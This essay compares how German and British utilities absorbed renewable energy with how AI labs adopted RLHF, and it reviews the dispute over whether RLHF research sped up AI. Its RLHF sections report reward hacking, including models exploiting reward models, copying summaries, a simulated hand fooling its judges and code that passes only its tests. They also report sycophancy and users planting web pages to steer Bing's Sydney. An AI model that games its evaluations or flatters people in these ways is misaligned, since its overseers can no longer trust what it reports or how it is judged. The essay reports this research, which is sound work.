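The utilities first tried to get rid of the law. They challenged it in the German courts in 1995 and appealed to the European Court of Justice in 1998, but the European court ruled against them in 2001. They also pressed the government to cut the tariffs, and it proposed a cut in 1997. Environmental groups, metalworkers, farmers and churches demonstrated together against the proposal, and parliament voted it down. In 2004 the chief executive of E.ON was still complaining that "We cannot afford eco-policy at any price".

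Otherwise the utilities concentrated on buying other companies, expanding abroad and building new coal and gas plants to meet the growth in demand they expected at home. The renewable energy divisions they set up between 2007 and 2009 invested mainly outside Germany, for instance in British offshore wind. The companies evidently knew how to build wind farms, but they had less reason to do so in Germany, where each new turbine took business from their existing plants.

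Solar power then grew much faster than anyone had planned, from 6.6 terawatt-hours in 2009 to 34.9 in 2014, because panel prices fell faster than the tariffs did. This hurt the utilities, because they lost market share and the wholesale price of electricity fell. Grid operators first call on the plants that are cheapest to run, and wind and sunshine cost almost nothing. So on a sunny day they don't need the most expensive gas plants, whose costs would otherwise set the price for everyone. Economists call this drop in the wholesale price the merit order effect.

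The recession after 2008 reduced demand at the same time. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government closed eight of Germany's seventeen nuclear reactors at once and set a timetable for closing the rest. Between 2008 and 2013 the utilities' share prices fell by 60 to 70 per cent. A confidential RWE paper warned that the fall in wholesale prices caused by solar power "may even threaten the company's survival".

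Geels and colleagues do not separate the damage done by renewables from that done by the recession and the nuclear closures, so only part of the fall is evidence that outsiders had beaten the incumbents. But the companies did reorganise around the new technologies. Wesche and Hendriks report that E.ON split in two in 2014, with renewables, local grids and customer services in one company and conventional power stations in the other. In 2015 Vattenfall put its German brown coal business up for sale, and RWE announced that it would move its renewables, grids and retail business into a separate company.

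### What auctions did to small owners

The tariffs were also becoming unpopular with the people who paid for them. The surcharge rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014, and about half of it went to solar power. The government exempted more and more businesses, so households paid a growing share. Many German solar panel makers went bankrupt as cheaper Chinese panels arrived, which weakened the argument that the tariffs created German jobs. The government cut support substantially in 2012 and again in 2014, when it also capped expansion.

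From 2017 the government replaced fixed tariffs with auctions for larger projects. It announces how much capacity it will support, developers name the price they would accept, and the lowest bids win. The winners still get a guaranteed price, so the ten farmers could in principle borrow as before. But they have to pay for wind measurements, legal advice and a bid before they know whether they will get that price. Suppose this costs €50,000 and half of all bids succeed. A developer with twenty sites can expect to win about ten times and recover the cost of the failures from the successes, but the farmers have one site and an even chance of losing a quarter of their savings. Wesche and Hendriks say that bidding required capabilities and resources that suited big players.

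The ownership figures are consistent with this, but they don't show that auctions were the main cause. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Share of private individuals involved in renewables production falls in Germany*, private individuals and farmers owned 40 per cent of renewable capacity in 2019, compared with more than half about ten years earlier. The German Renewable Energies Agency put the citizens' share at 47 per cent of 73 gigawatts in 2012. It left out offshore wind and may have defined the category a little differently, but the share seems to have been falling well before the first auctions. Earlier tariff cuts and the arrival of professional investors must explain some of the decline. The capacity citizens owned still grew, from roughly 34 gigawatts in 2012 to 48 in 2019.

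Much of the share that citizens lost went to investors from outside both the movement and the old power industry. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Gemeinsam gestalten und profitieren* (2025) breaks down by owner the 118.3 gigawatts of renewable capacity installed in Germany by 2019. Project developers held 14.2 per cent, banks and funds 14.1 per cent and commercial firms 13.2 per cent. The three largest utilities (RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall) held only 5.8 per cent, and other energy suppliers 11.4 per cent.

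Small owners remain important in solar power. Agora Energiewende's *Installierte PV-Leistung in Deutschland 2025 nach Anlagensegment* (2026) puts Germany's installed solar capacity at 118 gigawatts, of which 38 come from systems of 25 kilowatts or less on buildings, a size that suits a house or a small business. In wind, where projects are bigger, citizens' energy communities now operate about one turbine in fifteen, according to the science news service idw.

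### Britain paid the incumbents to change

Britain used auctions from the start. It privatised its electricity industry in 1990, and six companies came to dominate the market. To support nuclear power, the government made electricity companies buy a certain amount of it and compensated them with money from a levy on fossil fuels. Advocates of renewables argued that their technologies weren't fossil fuels either, and won a share of the subsidy. The government awarded contracts to the lowest bidders in five rounds. The bidding was complicated enough to deter most small groups. Many companies bid so low that they could not afford to build, and developers completed only 30 per cent of the winning projects.

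In 2002 the government switched to the Renewables Obligation, which required each utility to supply a rising share of its electricity from renewable sources. A utility could generate this electricity itself, buy certificates from other generators, or pay a penalty of 3 pence per kilowatt-hour. For the ten farmers this would have been worse than the German system, since their income would have depended on two fluctuating prices, one for electricity and one for certificates. A utility that built its own wind farm could use the certificates to meet its obligation.

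Geels and Turnheim (2022), in *Electricity System*, reproduce ownership figures for onshore wind in 2004. Utilities and other companies owned 98 per cent of British capacity and 55 per cent of German capacity. Farmers and cooperatives owned nearly all of the rest, which came to 45 per cent in Germany and 1.5 per cent in Britain. (The German survey of 2010 must have counted most of the farmers who owned turbines as households, or their share could hardly have dropped to 1.8 per cent.)

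Government pressure increased after the Climate Change Act of 2008, which committed Britain to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. Offshore wind farms began to receive two certificates per megawatt-hour instead of one and a half. A reform in 2013 introduced Contracts for Difference, in which the government guarantees generators a price. It tops up their income when the market price is lower, and they pay back the surplus when it is higher. This removes the same risk as a German feed-in tariff, but developers have to win the contract in an auction, so it does little for outsiders who cannot win one.

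The utilities built what the government paid for. Offshore wind suited them because it needs a lot of capital and, like coal and nuclear power, is produced in large, central plants. Some owners of coal plants extended the plants' lives by converting them to burn wood and other biomass. Britain did introduce a feed-in tariff for small producers in 2010, as a concession to backbench members of parliament who wanted something in return for supporting nuclear power and offshore wind. It ended the tariff in 2019. In 2014 the country had more than 5,000 community energy groups, with a combined capacity of 60 megawatts out of a national total of almost 83,000.

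### Four kinds of change in an electricity system

To describe how deep the British changes went, Geels and Turnheim sort innovations into four kinds, based on whether they improve or replace a component and whether they alter the connections between components.

- Modular incrementalism improves existing components and leaves the connections alone. Refrigerators that use less electricity are an example.
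- Modular substitution replaces a component but still leaves the connections alone. Britain replaced coal with gas, then coal and gas with wind, and filament light bulbs with LEDs. Converting a coal plant to biomass is a partial substitution.
- Architectural stretching keeps the components and extends the connections between them, for instance with cables to offshore wind farms and to other countries.
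- Architectural reshaping changes both. If batteries store surplus power, and factories and homes use more electricity when the wind blows, demand starts to follow supply instead of the other way round.

Geels and Turnheim conclude that modular changes account for most of Britain's progress. These changes were comparatively easy because the grid separates generation from consumption. Households couldn't tell whether their kettles ran on coal or wind, and didn't have to agree to anything, though they paid for the investment through bills and taxes.

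Emissions from British power stations nonetheless fell by 71 per cent between 1990 and 2019. Coal's share of generation dropped from 69 to 2 per cent, and renewables reached 39 per cent. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Renewables don't account for the entire fall in emissions, since much of the switch from coal to gas happened in the 1990s for commercial reasons, and electricity supply shrank by 18 per cent after 2005. The utilities changed their investments and acquired new technical skills, but mostly kept their business models.

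The switch to wind and solar has begun to reshape the rest of the power system. Because wind and solar output varies with the weather, storage and flexible demand have become more valuable. But the companies that run local grids have been slow to adopt them, and the largest generators lobbied against equal treatment for flexible demand when the government designed payments for backup capacity.

### The technology's success and the movement's

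Wind and solar power have clearly succeeded. In Germany, renewables reached a third-quarter record of 65.4 per cent of generation in 2026, according to Destatis' *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026* (2026). They covered 60.7 per cent of consumption from January to September, according to Kyllmann's *Renewables cover 61% of Germany’s electricity needs so far this year* (2026). Good wind helped. Coal generation also rose, by 15.8 per cent over the same quarter of 2025, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German renewable power share hits third-quarter high, but coal output also up* (2026). The government's target is for renewables to cover 80 per cent of consumption by 2030.

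The German activists who pioneered these technologies got some of what they wanted. Many wanted to end nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. They also wanted citizens to own the new plants, and they had great success with this at first but less later. In Britain, wind power replaced coal with hardly any citizen ownership. A new technology can completely replace an old one while the same companies stay in charge. Likewise, every frontier lab could adopt a training method that alignment researchers invented without developing AI as cautiously as some of those researchers had hoped.

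Perhaps ownership shouldn't matter much, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever owns the power station. In *The Great Reconfiguration*, Geels and Turnheim quote the political scientist James Meadowcroft, who wrote that "Our concern should be solving societal problems not tilting at 'systems'". They criticise those who expect a low-carbon economy to require overthrowing capitalism, partly because such accounts can't explain why electricity has decarbonised so much faster than heating. The British case supports them, because strong policy cut emissions deeply while the market stayed private and the big companies stayed big. Germany's movement wanted to close nuclear plants, an aim that conflicted with cutting emissions. After the closures of 2011, coal filled part of the gap, and emissions from power generation rose from 304 million tonnes that year to 317 million in 2013.

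This is a good argument for judging energy policy by its emissions, but ownership can affect emissions too. British policy favoured converted coal plants over small, dedicated biomass plants, even though the small plants had better carbon performance. In 2014 the government admitted it had miscalculated the savings from large-scale biomass.

Ownership also affects how much opposition a project meets. British developers often applied hurriedly for planning permission after winning a contract, and residents got the noise and the altered view while the profits went elsewhere. The approval rate for wind farms fell from 73 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2012. A hundred Conservative MPs signed a letter against wind subsidies, and the government stopped supporting new onshore wind farms for several years, reversing that decision only in 2020. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, which advocates citizen ownership,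 cites an estimate that citizens could supply about 42 per cent of the new renewable capacity Germany needs by 2030, though this is an estimate of what is possible rather than a forecast.

Political support matters most when a government wants to scale back a policy. In 1997 German farmers and citizens with a stake in wind power helped to defeat a tariff cut. They could not prevent the cuts of 2012 and 2014, but by then renewables supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. British utilities had less reason to defend any particular technology, because they could earn money from gas or nuclear power instead. When the government cut support for onshore wind, solar power and biomass in 2015, Geels and colleagues expected the utilities' shift towards renewables to weaken, but renewables kept growing, helped by falling costs and projects already under way. The government also raised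 its climate target in 2019.

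## How learning from human feedback became the core of chatbots

Frontier labs have thoroughly adopted one product of alignment research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers with long-term worries about AI, most of them at OpenAI, developed it between 2017 and 2022. By mid-2023, it was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

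### Goals that are hard to write down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a reward formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot might maximise the formula without making anything a person would eat. The researchers link this difficulty to the worry that AI systems in general would pursue objectives that differ from ours.

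People who can't write the formula can usually still recognise a good result, even one they could never demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. The idea was to have people judge what the system does so it could learn what they want.

Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, also had a longer-term plan. Once AI does work that people can't easily judge, their approval is no longer good evidence that it is doing what they want. By about 2018 alignment researchers had several proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. All required a machine that could learn from slow and expensive human judgments. Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical, so he set out to show that the simplest version worked. The essay *What just happened?*,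 a critical history by a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, agrees that Christiano and his collaborators justified RLHF as a first step towards these more ambitious methods.

### The algorithm

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. If someone asks it a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF changes its behaviour in three steps, which a lab can repeat.

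First, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeller picks the best one. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because the comparisons were much more consistent.

In the second step, the lab trains a reward model to predict those choices. This is another neural network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number, r, for each answer. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

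P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The lab then adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log P(the answer the labeller preferred)

Suppose someone asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old could understand. Answer A is short and plain, while answer B is longer and uses the term "Rayleigh scattering". The reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0, which implies that a labeller will choose A with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.0), or 0.38. The labeller chooses A, so the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97.

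Training now pushes A's score up and B's down, with a force proportional to the probability the reward model had given to the wrong answer, 0.62. After some adjustment, A might score 1.2 and B 0.4. The predicted probability of A is then 0.69, the loss has fallen to 0.37, and the force has halved to 0.31. Because the same network scores every answer, it will probably score other plain explanations a little higher too. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would change nothing, and labs usually fix the average at zero.

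In the third step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. People don't have to judge the answers at this stage, so a few tens of thousands of human choices can guide training on millions of answers.

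The reward model is only an approximation, however, and a language model that practises long enough will find answers that it overrates. The lab therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

Here β sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose the model in training is eight times as likely to write answer A as the original model was. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8 = 0.21, and the net reward for A is 1.2 − 0.21 = 0.99. Suppose also that the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 2.0 to an answer that compliments the reader in every sentence. The original model would hardly ever have written that answer, and the new one is a million times as likely to. The penalty is now 0.1 × log 1,000,000 = 1.38, which leaves a net reward of 0.62, so A, the sensible answer, still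 scores higher. With β at 0.03, the flattering answer would have scored higher, at 1.59 to A's 1.14.

### From backflips to summaries

Christiano and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true score from the system. Instead, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two each, and picked the better clip in each pair. With 700 of these choices, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score.

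The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 choices per game. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, whose short clips were confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences don't mean much.

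The team also used 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score. They estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. This was a fairly direct answer to the objection that human judgment was too expensive.

When the team collected all the feedback at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. People had to keep judging the system's behaviour as it changed.

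Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Labellers read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations. When they were asked to reward cheerful continuations, 5,000 choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuation 88 per cent of the time.

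Summarising was harder. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the model was mostly copying: 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98 per cent in its news summaries, came straight from the source. A simple rule that copied the first three sentences did slightly better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copied text, since it is quick to find and nearly always accurate. The model had learned to produce what labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

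The researchers also made a mistake that shows how strongly the reward shapes a model's behaviour. A bug reversed the reward's sign, but the model still wrote fluently. Because the researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem once the run had finished.

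Ziegler and colleagues argued that the work mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, people needed a way to correct the mistakes a model makes when it only imitates text. For safety, future oversight methods would need humans and machines to communicate in ordinary language. So as early as 2019, the developers of RLHF were presenting it as something that could help people with no interest in alignment.

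In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the problem with the labellers. They trained them carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected judgments in large batches, which made quality easier to check. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. They published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

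People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times the size that had learned by imitating human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, but people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

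In the same experiments, Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimising too hard. They trained several versions against an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, the summaries at first improved. Then human approval fell while the predicted reward remained high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers developing the method had produced early evidence that a reward model can't stand in for human judgment under heavy optimisation.

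### InstructGPT

OpenAI sold software developers access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The model was powerful but awkward to use, because customers had to phrase their requests so that the answer they wanted was a likely continuation of the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's alignment team applied RLHF to these customers' requests.

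OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was much quicker than comparing two at a time. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings how to score answers. The language model was then trained on 31,000 prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

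In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Most requests were for writing or ideas, and GPT-3 had not been trained to follow requests, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. Comparing models of equal size is more informative. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples. They preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a model trained only on the contractors' written answers. Imitation therefore accounted for part of the improvement, but RLHF added a good deal.

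The results on safety were more modest. In tasks where answers should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models added information that was not in it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They produced toxic text about a quarter less often than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less often without that instruction. They showed no clear improvement in bias. When told to be offensive, they were much more offensive than GPT-3 because they followed instructions better.

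Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF at first made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. They called this an alignment tax and warned that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They removed most of it by mixing in more of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. RLHF also took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with it took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

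In Geels and Schot's terms, RLHF was a deliberately symbiotic innovation. It was added to the end of the existing training process, used less than 2 per cent as much computing as the step before it, and solved a problem that customers were complaining about. Ouyang and colleagues even suggested that, for their customers' tasks, money spent on alignment brought a better return at the time than money spent on larger models. OpenAI could accept that alignment was a good investment and still go on building larger models.

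### How safety teams' work became products

Most of what is publicly known about the next stage comes from memoirs, interviews and books. *What just happened?* draws on its author's time at two of the labs and on what colleagues said. Its author is openly hostile to the labs' reasoning, so its factual claims deserve more trust than its judgments of people's motives.

By 2021 Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was leading work at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet before answering. He argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared mainly about alignment joined him for that reason. ChatGPT later used much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described it as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable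 browsing.

According to comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of early work on RLHF, OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly. For text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT, it used a reward model and PPO. One commenter quotes a Reuters report that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. People still dispute how much of that success RLHF explains and whether RLHF sped up AI development as a whole.

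Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the method at OpenAI and co-authored the 2019 paper, brought it to DeepMind. Senior people there had expected progress to come from systems that act in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to language models. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a conversational model trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the work as a contribution to alignment, and the experience later helped DeepMind develop Gemini, Google's main family of models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that such a simple method would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

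In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic set out to train a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues summarise these terms as meaning that the model should help users with their tasks, avoid making things up or misleading people, and cause no physical, psychological or social harm. In a second paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Anthropic applied RLHF to this aim, paying workers to hold open-ended conversations with the model and judge its replies. This line of work led to Claude.

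*What just happened?* treats this as the point where alignment and product development stopped being distinct. It argues that Anthropic had no assistant that needed aligning and built one in order to align it. That is fair, but the researchers needed a general assistant to find out how one misbehaves, since alignment research until then had mostly consisted of theory and experiments on toy problems. However, the same reason would justify building each more capable system in turn.

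### What the labs adopted and what they left behind

Within about five years, the labs brought nearly the whole technique from research papers into commercial systems, including the comparisons, the reward model and the penalty for drifting. The labs also changed how they judged their models. InstructGPT was judged mainly by how often people preferred its answers, rather than by its scores on academic tests.

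This could count as a change in selection criteria, and so as transformation, but a shallow one, because a company already wants to know which version of its product customers like. The labs also gave the word "aligned" a narrower meaning. When a request was harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They left the hard decisions about refusing requests to later work. The harms they measured, such as insults, sexual content and violence, matter to a company with customers, but they are very different from the loss of control over advanced AI that had motivated Christiano.

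Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their models to the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on requests from OpenAI's customers. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison.

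The labs mostly dropped the second half of the plan, the better methods of judging that RLHF was supposed to lead to. Stiennon and colleagues were especially interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help them. OpenAI did some early work on this by summarising whole books. But companies could sell assistants without solving the general problem, and human labellers remained the standard judges until labs began to substitute AI feedback, largely because it was cheaper and easier to scale.

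In 2023 Casper and colleagues compiled the problems of RLHF and sorted them into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need some other method. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is not sharp. They class careless or unrepresentative labellers as a tractable problem. The most important fundamental problem is that people can't reliably judge difficult work. In one study they cite, people looking for errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical ones, even with as much time as they wanted.

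RLHF also rewards a model when it fools the people judging it. In an early robotics experiment, human judges watched a simulated hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it looked as if it was grasping. Chatbots can mislead people more subtly, by sounding confident when they are wrong or by agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy RLHF causes, since models trained only to predict text also show it.

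Comparisons also discard information about how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues imagine two kinds of action. The first is always worth 1. The second is worth 10, but the judge notices its value only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. The second is worth at least 4 on average, yet it loses 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the first higher. Similarly, when people disagree, a single reward model fits the majority's choices and treats the minority's as noise.

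Little of this would have surprised the people who invented the method. Ziegler's labellers had rewarded copying in 2019, and Stiennon's reward model had stopped tracking human preferences in 2020. Christiano had wanted RLHF partly so that researchers could find its failures in practice and move on to something better. Casper and colleagues called for more scrutiny of the relationship between "RLHF as an alignment strategy and RLHF as an engineering tool". RLHF was already a success as an engineering tool, and companies had no commercial need to wait for the rest of the alignment strategy.

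On this evidence, RLHF is mainly a case of absorption. It changed what the labs sold, since chat assistants became their central product. In that respect it resembles the add-ons that Geels and Schot describe as leading to further changes. But nothing in its history suggests that RLHF led a lab to postpone a model, give up a capability or slow down.

### Rewards from checked answers

RLHF was a response to goals that nobody can write down. A lab doesn't need a reward model when a computer can check the result, as when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program can be tested to see whether it runs correctly. The lab can instead give the language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

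This approach became prominent with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described how it had trained a comparable model, R1. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used automatic checks instead of a learned reward model, which it expected the language model to exploit. In a later stage of training, it added reward models trained on preferences, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful in general conversation.

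The division of labour in 2026 appears broadly similar. Much of the training in mathematics and programming uses automatically checked answers, while human preferences, or AI judgments that stand in for them, shape a model's tone, refusals and open-ended writing. The leading American labs publish too little about their training to show how much of it uses each method. RLHF is no longer the only important form of reinforcement learning for language models, but automatic checks can't replace it everywhere. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' requests, 57 per cent were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, and there is no automatic test of whether a letter of condolence, for example, is well written.

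Checking a model's answers can miss flaws, just as a reward model can. A coding model can earn its reward by writing a program that handles only the cases in the test, and a person who can't understand the program may well approve it too.

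## The dispute over whether RLHF research sped up AI

If RLHF brought powerful AI closer, then adopting it did transform frontier development by speeding it up, the opposite of what most alignment researchers wanted.

Paul Christiano answered this charge in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, in a defence of his work on RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, disputed the defence in the comments. Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, reopened the argument in August 2026 and extended it to three labs.

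### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. He expected that a lab could have had a very similar effect by paying people to write good conversations and training a model to imitate them. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it talked directly to the public, it was easy to try, and few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

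Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was too strong, since the underlying model had also improved a good deal. His better argument was that RLHF can penalize what a model should never say, whereas examples of good conversation only teach it what to say. He therefore expected a company relying on examples alone to have much more trouble preventing the kind of outrageous statements that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots.

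The closest thing to a test is a comparison between text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and its successor text-davinci-003, which learned from a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. Another commenter had tried conversing with the older model and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so neither observation isolates the effect of the training method. Besides, a model that imitates highly rated answers is already learning from human feedback, so the comparison can't show what chatbots would have been like if nobody had worked on learning from human feedback.

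In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Others thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which had no RLHF, did not. It also searched the web, and users tried to steer it by planting pages for it to find. Ngo also cites Sydney as evidence, but states as fact that it was trained without RLHF, which was a guess in 2023.

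Ngo's other piece of evidence is the InstructGPT paper, which Christiano had co-authored but did not discuss in his defence. Ngo cites its main result, that labellers preferred a small model to a GPT-3 over a hundred times its size. He wrongly says the larger model had learned from written examples, and so credits RLHF with a gain that came from imitation and RLHF together. The paper's comparison of imitation with RLHF in models of equal size bears more directly on Christiano's claim. RLHF won that comparison about 73 per cent of the time.

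Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, also pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model to please its labellers, so they probably overrated it. Ngo at first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still thinks Christiano should have addressed the result.

RLHF clearly made a better chatbot. But most of ChatGPT's first users had nothing to compare it with, so a somewhat worse version might have amazed them too. It is much less certain that OpenAI could have kept that version from disgracing the company.

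### Who else would have built it?

Christiano also argued that RLHF was bound to come. He thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help.

Habryka was not persuaded. He said no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training since the release of GPT-3. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also considered Schulman poor evidence, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the work if somebody had convinced him that it would speed up AI.

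Christiano also argued that safety researchers do little to speed up AI, because they are a small fraction of the people working on it, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

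But a headcount is a weak guide when a few people remove an obstacle that was holding up everyone else. Christiano accepted that the details of a case could overturn the general rule, and Habryka claimed that RLHF was such a case. More importantly for the later argument, Christiano also conceded that the best case against safety researchers was that they had helped train large language models in the first place.

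### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, largely because it set Google and Microsoft racing each other. Christiano called this estimate unreasonable. He argued that if one product got that much credit, the amounts credited to all the causes of AI investment (Google, good chips, GPT-4 and so on) would add up to far more than the actual investment.

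Habryka then explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that such a total could vary by half from year to year, and that products like ChatGPT accounted for half of that variation. The variation attributed to products is therefore $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly, and said he could probably agree that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 per cent.

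He also corrected his own objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Neither of them wrote down a formula for turning money into time, but a simple one reproduces most of their disagreement:

weeks gained = 52 × extra share of investment × years the extra lasts × effectiveness

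Effectiveness is 1 if 1 per cent more money produces 1 per cent more progress. It is lower if the money has diminishing returns, and higher if it goes to the most ambitious projects. The table uses 3.5 per cent, the middle of the agreed range, as the extra share.

| How long the extra investment lasts | Effectiveness | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months, until GPT-4 came out | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.9 |
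| 1 year | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 4 | 7.3 |
| 5 years | 1 | 9.1 |
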